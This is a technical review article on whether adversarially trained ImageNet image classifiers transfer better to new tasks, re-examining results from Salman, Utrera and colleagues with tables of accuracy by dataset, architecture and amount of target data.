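# Do adversarially trained models transfer better, and does that show they learn robust features?

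## What are robust features, and why would transfer learning reveal them?

Adversarial training teaches a machine-learning model to resist small changes to its inputs that are chosen to make it err. Researchers developed it mainly for security. Transfer learning reuses a model trained on one task, usually a large one, for another task with less data. In 2020 two research groups reported that adversarially trained image classifiers often did better than ordinary ones on new tasks, although they did worse on their original task. On the way to its answer, a network computes properties of an image, called features. The popular explanation for the better transfer is that adversarial training removes brittle features and leaves more general ones, closer to those that people use.

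Nearly all of this work starts from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

### Perturbations and the training that resists them

*Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) includes a photograph of a pig that an ImageNet classifier labels correctly. The same classifier labels the picture "airliner" once a pattern too faint for a person to notice is added. A small change of this kind, chosen to cause a model to make a mistake, is called an adversarial perturbation.

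Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear classifier to explain how an invisible change to an image can greatly change a model's output. A linear classifier multiplies each of n input values by a weight and sums the results. Shifting every value by a tiny amount ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by εmn, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. Each shift is too small to see, but their combined effect can be large because n is large (150,528 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels). Random noise of the same size has much less effect because its contributions mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way.

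Standard training looks for the model parameters θ that minimise the average loss L, a measure of error, over images x with labels y:

min over θ of E[ L(x, y; θ) ]

Adversarial training puts a maximum inside the average:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here δ is the perturbation and ε is the robustness radius, the largest perturbation allowed. Setting ε = 0 gives standard training. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this form the usual one. In practice, the training program takes a few steps that change the pixels to raise the loss, pulling the image back whenever it leaves the allowed radius. It then updates the parameters to lower the loss on the altered image, and repeats both stages. The search for the worst δ is approximate. The main reason to trust it is that Mądry and colleagues restarted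 it 100,000 times on individual images and kept reaching nearly the same loss.

The bars around δ denote a norm, a measure of size, and two norms are common. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 allows every colour value to change by up to 4 of its 255 steps. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With values scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 radius of 3 on a 224-by-224 image allows every value to change by about 2 steps in 255, or nine values to change from 0 to 1 while the rest stay the same. The same ε therefore allows different changes under the two norms.

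Training for robustness lowers clean accuracy, the accuracy on unperturbed test images. Salman and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, at ten ℓ2 radii (ε). The standard model classified 75.8% of ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 70.4% at ε = 1, 62.8% at ε = 3 and 56.1% at ε = 5.

### Useful features, robust and non-robust

The account of that price in terms of features comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Take a task with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, rescaled to have mean zero and variance one. It is useful, to degree ρ, if it goes with the label on average:

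E[ y·f(x) ] ≥ ρ, with ρ > 0

It is robustly useful, to degree γ, if it still does so after the worst allowed perturbation of each input:

E[ min over allowed δ of y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, with γ > 0

A useful non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary images, but a perturbation within the allowed radius can make it evidence against the correct label. Standard training doesn't favor robust features over non-robust ones, because both lower the loss.

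A toy problem in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows what adversarial training does with such features. One input, x₁, equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each of the many other inputs is almost pure noise, with a mean of η times the label and a variance of 1. Averaging these weak inputs leaves two features, x₁ and the average. The numbers below follow from the setting in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (2021), which has 100 weak inputs, η = 0.3 and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.6.

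| Feature | Usefulness | Clean accuracy | Usefulness under attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.90 | 95% | 0.30 | 95% |
| Pooled weak inputs | 0.95 | 99.9% | −0.95 | 0.1% |

A standard classifier puts most of its weight on the pool, which is right almost every time. An attack shifts each weak input by 0.6 against the label, which moves its average from 0.3 on the right side of zero to 0.3 on the wrong side, so the pool now points to the wrong label almost every time. The input x₁ also moves by 0.6, but it keeps its sign because it started at a distance of 1 from zero. Weight on the pool therefore raises the adversarial loss, and adversarial training removes it. The resulting classifier has 95% accuracy with or without an attack, almost five points below the standard classifier's clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues proved this result for linear classifiers when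 the weak inputs are slightly stronger than these (η of at least 0.4 when there are 100 of them).

The toy example makes the trade-off unavoidable by construction, and *A Closer Look* reports other researchers' doubts that real images work this way. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) found the same pruning in small networks trained to reconstruct 100 inputs from 20 internal values. Elimadi made 30 of the inputs large and 70 small, and the small ones stood in for non-robust features. Adversarial training dropped exactly those 70 at every setting tried, including two at which standard training dropped none. This confirms the mechanism when somebody has sorted the features by size beforehand, which nobody has done for the features of a photograph.

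For photographs, the best evidence is indirect. Ilyas and colleagues took images from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, perturbed each one until a standard model assigned it to a randomly chosen class, and relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with a picture of a frog labelled "truck", for example. Yet a new model trained on it correctly classified 63.3% of the original test images, compared with 95.3% for a model trained on the real data and 10% for guessing. The perturbations therefore contained real information about the classes. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the procedure on five sets of medical images and got accuracy well above chance on all of them, for example 59% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%.

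The definitions are less precise than the experiments. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, pointed out that a mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one can count as useful and non-robust, though all its information comes from the robust part. Ilyas and colleagues accepted the point but replied that such mixtures can't fully explain the results of a second version of their experiment. In that version, every class gets a fixed wrong label, so robust features would lead the new model to the wrong answer, yet it still reached 43.7% accuracy. I have found no clean definition that excludes these mixtures, and Goh called this an open problem.

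*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates perturbations that exploit non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which fool a model without using any feature that predicts the label. Ilyas and colleagues had also allowed for this possibility, so a robust model may differ from a standard one in more than its use of non-robust features.

### What transfer learning measures

Engineers reuse an ImageNet network in two main ways. Fixed-feature transfer keeps the pretrained weights and trains only a new linear classifier on the last-layer features. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the example of ResNet-18, which turns each picture into 512 numbers once its final 1,000-class layer is removed. To sort pets into 37 breeds, the engineer trains 18,981 new parameters and keeps more than 11 million pretrained ones fixed. Full-network transfer starts from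 the pretrained weights and retrains all of them on the target task. It takes more computation and usually gives higher accuracy.

Fixed-feature transfer tests features more directly than full-network transfer does. If the network maps two breeds to the same 512 numbers, no linear classifier on top can tell them apart, so target accuracy depends on what pretraining kept and on how easily a linear classifier can read it. (Salman and colleagues froze the pretrained network except for the running averages it uses to rescale its internal signals.) Full-network transfer can learn a missing feature from the target data, and sometimes it can learn nearly everything it needs that way. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) reports 93.3% accuracy on a dataset of car models when starting from pretrained weights and 92.7% when training the same network from scratch,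 so we can learn little about the pretrained features from a full-network score on those cars.

### Two opposite predictions

Kornblith and colleagues tested whether better ImageNet classifiers make better starting points for transfer learning. They compared 16 networks, with ImageNet accuracies from 71.6% to 80.8%, on 12 other image datasets. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average transfer accuracy was 0.99 for fixed features and 0.96 for full-network transfer. The ResNet-50 trained at ε = 3 has an ImageNet accuracy almost nine points below that of the weakest network in the comparison. If the same trend held for robust models, it would transfer worse than any of the 16.

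However, the 0.99 correlation was among networks that Kornblith and colleagues had retrained with one recipe. In the same study, the fixed-feature correlation was low and not statistically significant among publicly available networks, whose makers had used different recipes. Four training choices, including two common forms of regularisation (methods that restrain a model from fitting its training data too closely), changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point but changed fixed-feature transfer by about as much as the gap between the best and worst of the 16 networks. Adversarial training changes the recipe far more than any of these choices.

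Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) make the opposite prediction in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*. A prior here is a preference for some features over others that the designer builds into training. They reason that adversarial training makes a model insensitive to a set of perturbations that the researcher picks. People ignore small ℓ2 changes to an image, so a model trained to ignore them too should learn features more like ours. As evidence, Engstrom and colleagues reconstructed recognisable images from a robust network's last-layer features, even for classes absent from its training data, and concluded that the features were general.

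The weak step in the argument is inferring that a model learns general features because it ignores small changes to its input. Requiring this insensitivity rules out some features but doesn't select among the rest. In the toy problem, the robust classifier kept x₁ because it was large compared with the radius, which doesn't show whether x₁ would help with a different task. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature's usefulness relative to particular labels on particular data. If a new task's labels depend only on the weak inputs, the robust classifier has discarded the information the task needs, while the standard one has kept it.

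A feature can be general across conditions or across tasks, and it can have one kind of generality without the other. Mouton and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered accuracy on their tissue slides from 88.6% to 76.1%, but raised it from 24.9% to 45.8% when they blurred the images, added noise or degraded them in other ways. Robust models did better on such degraded images in four of the five datasets. These results show generality across conditions, since the task stayed the same, but transfer requires generality across tasks. *Natural Jammers* (2026) offers a more direct argument for that kind. It summarises work from 2023 contending that non-robust features are shortcuts, useful when a model learns from labels and of little use under other ways of learning. If that is right, a model that drops them loses little that would help with another task.

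### Three claims in one explanation

The 2020 experiments mostly favoured the robust models, and many readers took that as support for Engstrom and colleagues. The robust-features explanation, as this view will be called here, holds that robust models transfer better because training made them exchange non-robust features for more general, human-aligned ones. It bundles together three claims that need different evidence:

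- Robust models transfer better than standard ones. This is a claim about accuracy, and experiments on target tasks can settle it for the models and datasets they cover.
- They transfer better because their features are more general. This is a claim about cause. To support it, an experiment has to rule out other effects of adversarial training, such as a regularising effect like the ones that moved transfer so much in the networks of Kornblith and colleagues.
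- Those features are closer to the ones people use. This calls for a comparison with people, which no accuracy score on a target task supplies.

Better transfer, broadly useful features and features that people recognize don't always occur together. A network might transfer better only because its last-layer features suit a linear classifier, even though they contain no more information. A feature might help on dozens of tasks but correspond to nothing a person would notice. A detector for the shape of a spaniel's ears responds to something people recognize, but it doesn't help with aircraft. Microsoft's *Adversarial robustness as a prior for better transfer learning*, a post about the 2020 results, combines all three ideas in a caption that describes robust models as learning "more perceptually aligned representations which seem to transfer better". The post later calls the cause of the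 better transfer an open question.

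## Do robust ImageNet models transfer better than standard ones?

Accuracy scores can settle whether robust models transfer better than standard ones, which is one part of the robust-features explanation. In the larger of the two 2020 studies that tested this, Salman and colleagues found that their best robust model matched or beat their best standard model on nearly every task, sometimes by a wide margin. However, the individual network scores in their appendix suggest that the lead is solid on about five of the twelve datasets and comes mainly from one network architecture on most of the others.

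### Forty networks and twelve datasets

Salman and colleagues trained four kinds of network on ImageNet: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, and WRN-50-2 and WRN-50-4, which are versions of ResNet-50 with layers two and four times as wide. They trained each kind once in the standard way (ε = 0) and once adversarially at each of nine ℓ2 radii from 0.01 to 5. Every network made 90 passes through ImageNet on the same learning-rate schedule. The smallest radius allows one colour value to change by about 2.5 steps out of 255, or every value to change by less than a hundredth of a step.

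They then reused the 40 networks on twelve other image datasets, eleven of which Kornblith and colleagues had also used. For fixed-feature transfer, they trained a new final layer for 150 passes through the target data and tried two learning rates. They used the same settings for full-network transfer.

For each dataset, Salman and colleagues searched for the best standard network and the best robust one, then scored both in ten new runs with different random seeds so that one lucky run couldn't decide the result. The search still favours robust models a little, because it covers 36 robust networks and only four standard ones. The paper gives a single ImageNet accuracy for each network, which suggests they pretrained each network once and repeated only the transfer step. If so, an unusually good or bad pretraining run would affect all ten transfer runs.

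The loss in ImageNet accuracy from adversarial training depends heavily on the radius and the network. At ε = 3, ResNet-50 loses 13 points, ResNet-18 loses 16.7 and WRN-50-4 only 8.2. At radii up to 0.05, none of the four networks loses more than 0.7 points. In *VanillaBench* (2026), robust ImageNet models with a large ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 still score 8.5 to 20 points below standard models of the same architecture.

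### The headline results

The table gives the accuracy (%) of the best robust and the best standard model on each dataset, with the largest fixed-feature gaps first.

| Dataset | Fixed: robust | Fixed: standard | Gap | Full: robust | Full: standard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes, tiny pictures) | 81.16 | 60.08 | +21.08 | 89.22 | 86.20 | +3.02 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes, tiny pictures) | 95.50 | 81.29 | +14.21 | 98.70 | 97.72 | +0.98 |
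| Cars (196 models) | 51.35 | 44.54 | +6.81 | 91.37 | 91.37 | 0.00 |
| Aircraft (100 models) | 44.24 | 38.52 | +5.72 | 86.26 | 86.19 | +0.07 |
| Food (101 dishes) | 69.32 | 65.73 | +3.59 | 89.10 | 88.61 | +0.49 |
| SUN397 (397 kinds of scene) | 58.80 | 56.02 | +2.78 | 64.97 | 63.90 | +1.07 |
| Caltech-101 (101 kinds of object) | 92.54 | 90.01 | +2.53 | 95.67 | 94.85 | +0.82 |
| Birdsnap (500 bird species) | 50.75 | 48.40 | +2.35 | 76.41 | 75.90 | +0.51 |
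| Caltech-256 (257 kinds of object) | 85.16 | 82.87 | +2.29 | 87.92 | 86.54 | +1.38 |
| Flowers (102 species) | 92.05 | 91.83 | +0.22 | 96.94 | 97.13 | −0.19 |
| Pets (37 breeds) | 92.08 | 91.92 | +0.16 | 94.36 | 94.43 | −0.07 |
| Textures (47 kinds) | 70.38 | 70.32 | +0.06 | 77.05 | 76.11 | +0.94 |

With fixed features, the robust model outperforms the standard one on all twelve datasets, by an average of 5.2 points. More than half of the total gain comes from the two CIFAR datasets, and without them the average is 2.7 points. The two models are nearly tied on Flowers, Pets and Textures.

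With full-network transfer, the robust model's average lead shrinks to less than one percentage point. It wins by a statistically significant margin on eight datasets and ties on the other four. When both models are nearly perfect, though, a small gap in accuracy can mean a large cut in mistakes. On CIFAR-10 the error rate falls from 2.28% to 1.30%, so the robust model makes 43% fewer mistakes, compared with only 4% fewer on Food.

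The near ties between robust and standard models are effectively ties. In the conference version of the paper, Salman and colleagues averaged three runs and reported the highest score over all settings, without running new seeds for the final comparison. When they moved to the stricter procedure, the large gaps hardly changed, but four of the small ones changed sign: Flowers in both kinds of transfer, and Aircraft and Pets in full-network transfer.

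The CIFAR gains also appear when networks are trained against ℓ∞ instead of ℓ2 perturbations. Salman and colleagues trained such networks and tested them on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With fixed features, a ResNet-50 trained at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 scored 93.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 78.2% for a standard ResNet-50.

### Finding and outlining objects

Salman and colleagues also tested object detection, where a model draws a box around each object and names it, and instance segmentation, where it also marks each object's outline. They started the detection systems from ResNet-50 networks, retrained them with the default settings of a public software library, and scored them by average precision (AP). AP runs from 0 to 100 and rises as a model finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms.

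The robust networks were slightly better starting points than the standard one. On PASCAL VOC, a small detection dataset, the best of twelve robust networks reached an average precision (AP) of 53.87, compared with 52.80 for the standard network. On the larger COCO dataset, the robust and standard scores were 40.07 and 39.80 for detection, and 37.08 and 36.92 for outlining objects (segmentation).

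One reviewer of the paper by Salman and colleagues called its COCO gain "close to the error margin", and another noted that COCO scores can vary by about 0.3 AP between repeated runs. Each published COCO score averages four runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so noise in retraining is unlikely to explain the whole detection gap of 0.27 AP. But all four standard runs started from the same pretrained network, and the robust score comes from the best of several robust networks.

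On COCO detection, switching to a different standard network helps about as much as using a robust one. The library's default settings suit a slightly different release of ResNet-50, and the standard network from that release scores 0.07 AP higher than the best robust network.

### How much of the lead comes from one architecture?

Salman and colleagues chose the architecture separately for robust and standard models, so their headline comparison can be between a wide robust network and a narrower standard one. Their appendix gives every network's score at every radius, so we can also compare robust and standard models of the same architecture. The next table shows how many points higher the best of the nine robust models scores than the standard one with fixed features.

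| Dataset | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | WRN-50-2 | WRN-50-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | +19.3 | +21.5 | +20.5 | +23.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | +15.7 | +15.2 | +13.9 | +15.7 |
| Cars | +2.3 | +2.8 | +2.2 | +7.7 |
| Aircraft | +2.7 | +4.6 | +3.6 | +8.4 |
| Food | +0.2 | +0.5 | −0.1 | +4.2 |
| SUN397 | −0.4 | +0.1 | −1.0 | +2.8 |
| Caltech-101 | +3.2 | +2.1 | +1.7 | +3.4 |
| Birdsnap | +0.3 | +0.8 | +1.1 | +5.3 |
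| Caltech-256 | +0.8 | +0.3 | +0.6 | +2.4 |
| Flowers | +0.5 | 0.0 | −0.9 | +1.2 |
| Pets | −0.5 | +0.4 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Textures | −0.8 | +2.1 | −1.2 | +2.5 |

All four architectures gain clearly on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Cars, Aircraft and Caltech-101. On the other datasets, the first three architectures gain little or nothing. The best robust ResNet-50 gains less than one point on Birdsnap, Caltech-256, Food, Pets and SUN397, and nothing on Flowers. Even these small gains are probably overstated, because the highest of nine noisy scores tends to beat a single score.

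WRN-50-4's average gain on the ten non-CIFAR datasets is 3.8 points, compared with 0.8 for ResNet-18, 1.4 for ResNet-50 and 0.6 for WRN-50-2. In the appendix, it has the highest robust score on all twelve datasets but the highest standard score on only two. Without WRN-50-4, the average lead of the best robust model on the ten non-CIFAR datasets drops from 2.6 points to 0.8. The 3.5-point lead on Food almost disappears, and on SUN397 the best standard model scores higher.

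WRN-50-4 gets most of its gain at the smallest radius, ε = 0.01. Its CIFAR-10 accuracy rises from 79.81% at ε = 0 to 89.90% at ε = 0.01, while the accuracies of the other three architectures change by −1.6, +2.5 and −0.3 points. On Aircraft, WRN-50-4 gains 8.0 points at ε = 0.01 and only 0.4 more at its best radius. On Birdsnap, Food, Flowers and SUN397, its best radius is 0.01.

If robustness were the cause, WRN-50-4 would have to be far more sensitive to the radius than its relatives. ResNet-50 needs ε = 0.25 to reach about the same CIFAR-10 accuracy that WRN-50-4 reaches at ε = 0.01, a radius 25 times smaller. A simpler explanation is that the standard WRN-50-4 differs from the nine robust ones in something besides robustness, and is an unusually poor starting point for transfer. This is possible even though its ImageNet accuracy is close to that of the ε = 0.01 model (77.91% compared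 with 78.02%), because Kornblith and colleagues found that changes in the training recipe can greatly worsen fixed-feature transfer while barely changing ImageNet accuracy.

This reading is an inference from the appendix. Salman and colleagues say they trained all their networks with the same procedure. They also say they used fewer radii for WRN-50-4 because they lacked computing power, but the appendix lists all ten, so they may have trained some of these networks later than the others. There seems to be no published replication of the standard WRN-50-4 result, and Salman and colleagues don't seem to have commented on it.

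A failed transfer run is a less likely explanation, because WRN-50-4 is weak at ε = 0 on nearly every dataset, and in full-network transfer too. In full-network transfer on CIFAR-100, going from ε = 0 to ε = 0.01 adds 2.7 points for WRN-50-4 and at most 0.5 for the others. The appendix does seem to contain one failed run, on Cars, where WRN-50-4 scores 38.8% at ε = 0.5 but 49.5% and 48.7% at the radii on either side. Training a few more standard WRN-50-4 networks from different random seeds would show whether this one was weak by chance.

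### How strong are the standard baselines?

The large CIFAR gains appear in every architecture tested, so they can't be due to one unusual network. But they may be partly due to how Salman and colleagues trained the new final layer, because other researchers have got much higher fixed-feature scores from standard networks.

Linear classifiers that Kornblith and colleagues trained on the features of a standard ResNet-50 reached 91.8% on CIFAR-10, 76.0% on CIFAR-100, 58.5% on Aircraft and 59.5% on Cars. The standard ResNet-50 of Salman and colleagues scored 79.6%, 57.9%, 37.3% and 44.5% on the same four datasets. The standard ResNet-50 in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020) did better than both, with 93.6% on CIFAR-10 and 61.0% on Aircraft, though it was trained for 1,000 passes through ImageNet, on more heavily altered images.

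Kornblith and colleagues' standard ResNet-50 scored higher than the best robust network of any width on eight of the eleven datasets that both studies used, all except CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Pets. Against that baseline, the robust models' lead would be 3.7 points instead of 14.2 on CIFAR-10, and 5.2 points instead of 21.1 on CIFAR-100.

We can't simply subtract one study's scores from the other's, because robust networks might also do better under Kornblith and colleagues' procedure. They fitted each classifier with a more exact method and chose its regularisation strength from 45 values, while Salman and colleagues used a fixed number of training passes, one regularisation strength and two learning rates. The two standard ResNet-50s also differ slightly in design and training, but their scores are much closer under full-network transfer, within 2.5 points of each other on all eleven datasets.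 This suggests that the low fixed-feature scores come mainly from the fixed-feature procedure. The large gaps may then partly reflect how well robust features suit that way of training a classifier, as well as what information the features contain.

Another problem is that the "fixed" features changed somewhat during transfer. Salman and colleagues left the running averages of batch normalisation unfrozen, so these adjusted to the target images. Batch normalisation rescales each internal signal by its average and spread. Other researchers freeze the running averages along with the weights, as in the linear tests of *Revisiting Contrastive Methods for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations* (2021).

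The adjustment could help or hurt, and it may affect robust and standard networks differently. It probably matters most for images that look least like ImageNet photographs, such as CIFAR pictures enlarged from 32 by 32 pixels. No study seems to have measured how it affects this comparison.

An outside group has confirmed the robust networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, trained a linear classifier on the features of one of Salman and colleagues' ℓ∞-robust ImageNet networks and got 92.4% on CIFAR-10. Retraining the whole network gave 98.6%. Both figures are close to the original ones. Nern and colleagues didn't test a standard network, so their experiment doesn't measure the gap between robust and standard networks.

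Nern and colleagues also attacked the new linear classifier with adversarial perturbations, and its CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 92.4% to 15.8%. On a dataset of larger photographs of scenes, accuracy fell only from 91.2% to 85.3%. They think the enlarged CIFAR pictures are too different from ImageNet for the robustness to carry over. Features from a robust model can therefore be very useful on a new task without being robust there, which complicates the idea that they transfer well because they are robust.

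### Do accuracy and robustness help separately?

Kornblith and colleagues had found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy transfer better, but here the less accurate networks often transferred better. Salman and colleagues suggest that both patterns can hold. They hypothesize that higher ImageNet accuracy improves transfer among equally robust models, and that greater robustness improves it among equally accurate ones. Adversarial training raises robustness but lowers accuracy, so it can improve or worsen transfer overall.

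To test the role of accuracy, they trained six more architectures, each at ε = 0 (standard) and ε = 3 (robust), and used full-network transfer. The most accurate robust network scored 66.1% on ImageNet and 98.7% on CIFAR-10, while the least accurate scored 41.0% and 96.0%. A linear fit to ImageNet accuracy explains 97% of the variance in CIFAR-10 accuracy among the six robust networks and 79% among the six standard ones. Between the least and most accurate networks, CIFAR-10 accuracy rises by about 0.11 points per ImageNet point at ε = 3 and 0.14 at ε = 0.

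Accuracy still matters among robust models, but the tighter fit at ε = 3 doesn't hold across datasets. Salman and colleagues repeated the test on six more datasets, and R² was higher for the robust networks on only three of the seven. Six networks are also too few for a stable estimate. On Flowers, one robust network scored 27% while the other five scored above 91%, and that single result largely determines the fit.

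The role of robustness is harder to test, because researchers can't keep ImageNet accuracy fixed and change the radius without changing something else. The appendix contains one fairly good match between a ResNet-50 trained at ε = 1, which scores 70.4% on ImageNet, and a standard ResNet-18, which scores 69.8%. With fixed features, the robust network does better on eight of the twelve datasets. Its lead is 17 points on CIFAR-10, 4.8 on Caltech-101 and 3.1 on Aircraft, but only 0.1 on SUN397. It does worse on Birdsnap, Flowers, Pets and Textures. However, some of the robust network's wins could come from its size, because ResNet-50 is a larger network and gives the linear classifier 2,048 numbers per image, while ResNet-18 gives it 512.

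Comparing robust and standard versions of the same architecture removes the difference in size but brings back the difference in accuracy. In the six-architecture test, the ε = 3 networks beat their standard counterparts every time on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but lost 29 of 30 comparisons on the other five datasets. The hypothesis allows either effect to be stronger, so both results are consistent with it and do little to test it. Salman and colleagues say that their findings are consistent with robust models having better features, but that the reason for the better transfer remains open.

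### Wider networks

Earlier work found that making standard networks wider doesn't improve transfer and can hurt it. Salman and colleagues report the same for their standard networks, but say that robust ones transfer better as they get wider. They suggest that even wider networks might increase the advantage of robust models.

For standard networks, the evidence for a plateau depends on the same odd WRN-50-4. Going from ResNet-50 to WRN-50-2 improves fixed-feature accuracy on eleven of the twelve datasets, but doubling the width again lowers it on ten. If the standard WRN-50-4 transfers poorly for some unrelated reason, there is little sign of a plateau.

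The results for strongly robust networks are more convincing. At ε = 3, fixed-feature accuracy rises on all twelve datasets with each step from ResNet-50 to WRN-50-2 to WRN-50-4. The gains are often small. For example, accuracy rises from 94.8% to 95.1% to 95.5% on CIFAR-10, and from 37.1% to 38.2% to 39.9% on Birdsnap.

Extra width also helps robust networks on ImageNet itself. Going from ResNet-50 to WRN-50-4 raises ImageNet accuracy by 6.8 points for robust networks at ε = 3, but by only 2.1 points for standard networks. If higher ImageNet accuracy improves transfer at a fixed radius, as the six-architecture test suggests, then wider robust networks should transfer better for that reason alone. A conference reviewer of Salman and colleagues' paper also pointed out that the wider networks are more complex and that the comparison includes only four networks. The reviewer suggested comparing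 more networks of different widths but equal complexity.

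## How does the advantage change with the amount of target data and the layers retrained?

Salman and colleagues always used the full target dataset, and they retrained either the last layer or the whole network. In *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020) varied both the number of target images and the number of layers they retrained. Their robust model sometimes led by more than 20 points with a few hundred images, but it led by less than one point with the full datasets.

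### The set-up

Utrera and colleagues took four ResNet-50 networks from a public library. The standard network had an ImageNet accuracy of 76.1%. The other three were adversarially trained, and their accuracies were 57.9% at an ℓ2 radius of 3, 62.4% at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 and 47.9% at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

The six target datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (photographed digits from house numbers), MNIST (handwritten digits), KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing). All six contain low-resolution images, which the researchers enlarged. They trained on random subsets of each dataset, doubling the size from 100 to 25,600 images, and then on the full dataset.

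A ResNet-50 consists mostly of 16 blocks, each with three convolutional layers, which scan an image with small filters. Utrera and colleagues retrained the final classifier plus the last zero, one, three or nine blocks, and froze all earlier layers. By their count, this produced 14,400 retrained models.

The study is less solid than that number suggests, because all the models come from four pretrained networks. The small subsets had 20 runs each, but the appendix lists only one run for each full dataset. Every run also used a learning rate of 0.1, ten times the highest rate that Salman and colleagues tried. Choosing a rate separately for each network might have widened or narrowed the gaps.

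### House numbers, from 100 images to 73,257

The effect is largest on SVHN. The table gives accuracy (%) with three blocks retrained, for the standard network and the one adversarially trained at an ℓ2 radius of 3. The "from scratch" column gives the accuracy of a network with all layers trained on SVHN alone, starting from random weights.

| Training images | Standard | Robust (ℓ2) | Gap | Mistakes avoided | From scratch |
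|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.50 | 37.90 | +14.40 | 19% | 19.14 |
| 400 | 37.30 | 61.97 | +24.67 | 39% | 19.36 |
| 1,600 | 62.14 | 77.84 | +15.70 | 41% | 19.60 |
| 6,400 | 82.63 | 90.46 | +7.83 | 45% | 83.87 |
| 25,600 | 92.24 | 94.36 | +2.12 | 27% | 94.93 |
| 73,257 (all) | 95.33 | 96.02 | +0.69 | 15% | 96.53 |

With 400 labelled images, the adversarially pretrained network does about as well as the standard one does with 1,600.

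The robust network avoids a growing share of the standard network's mistakes as the target data increases to 6,400 images. With more data, that share drops to a third of its peak. The advantage therefore fades later by this measure than by the accuracy gap in percentage points.

The full-data result is weak evidence about pretrained features. In the last column, a network trained from scratch beats the standard pretrained network from 6,400 images upward and the robust one from 25,600. The comparison isn't quite even, because the network trained from scratch can adjust every layer, while the pretrained networks have most of theirs frozen. Still, 73,257 house-number images are clearly enough to learn the task without ImageNet pretraining.

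### The other targets

The next table gives the same robust network's lead over the standard one, in points, on all six targets.

| Target | 100 images | 400 | 1,600 | 6,400 | 25,600 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | +14.4 | +24.7 | +15.7 | +7.8 | +2.1 | +0.7 |
| KMNIST | +17.5 | +19.2 | +10.9 | +6.9 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| MNIST | +15.1 | +6.2 | +2.7 | +1.4 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | +5.7 | +3.3 | +2.2 | +1.1 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
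| CIFAR-10 | +3.4 | +4.8 | +4.0 | +3.6 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | +0.6 | +3.2 | +7.8 | +3.8 | +0.6 | +0.8 |

On the full datasets, the robust network leads on all six, but by less than one percentage point each time. On Fashion-MNIST, the standard network overtakes it at 25,600 images, scoring 93.42% to the robust network's 93.24%, then falls behind again on the full dataset. Gaps this small are best read as ties. Leading on all six would have a 1-in-64 chance if each comparison were a coin toss, but the comparisons share the same two pretrained networks and so aren't independent.

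Utrera and colleagues say that robust models gain a larger relative advantage as labelled data gets scarcer, but this is true only of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. On the other four targets, the lead first grows with more data and then shrinks. CIFAR-100 is the clearest case. With 100 images, there is only one per class, which is too little data for better features to improve accuracy, and both networks get only about 8% right.

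On the full datasets, training from scratch beats this robust network on four of the six targets, all but CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST.

### Faster learning

Utrera and colleagues also tracked accuracy during retraining and found that the robust network improved faster. They measured this with 3,200 target images and repeated it with 800 and 12,800.

This result complicates the data-size comparison, because smaller subsets also got much less training. The networks adjusted their weights once per batch of 128 images, which comes to about 400 adjustments over 100 passes through 400 images, and about 86,000 over the 150 passes of the full SVHN run. A network that learns faster will look better after 400 adjustments, even if a slower one would eventually catch up on the same 400 images.

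When the network is trained from scratch, its SVHN accuracy jumps from 22.9% with 3,200 images to 83.9% with 6,400. This is probably because the shorter run ended before the network had learned much, rather than because the second 3,200 images contained that much new information. Short training could also explain part of the 24.7-point gap, so I would want to see the standard network trained for longer on the small subsets, with its own learning rate, before attributing the whole gap to a difference in what the features contain.

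### How many layers to retrain

Retraining one to three blocks usually worked best. All three robust networks did worse when only the final classifier or as many as nine blocks were retrained. Utrera and colleagues retrained three blocks in their main comparison because both the standard and the robust network did best with three.

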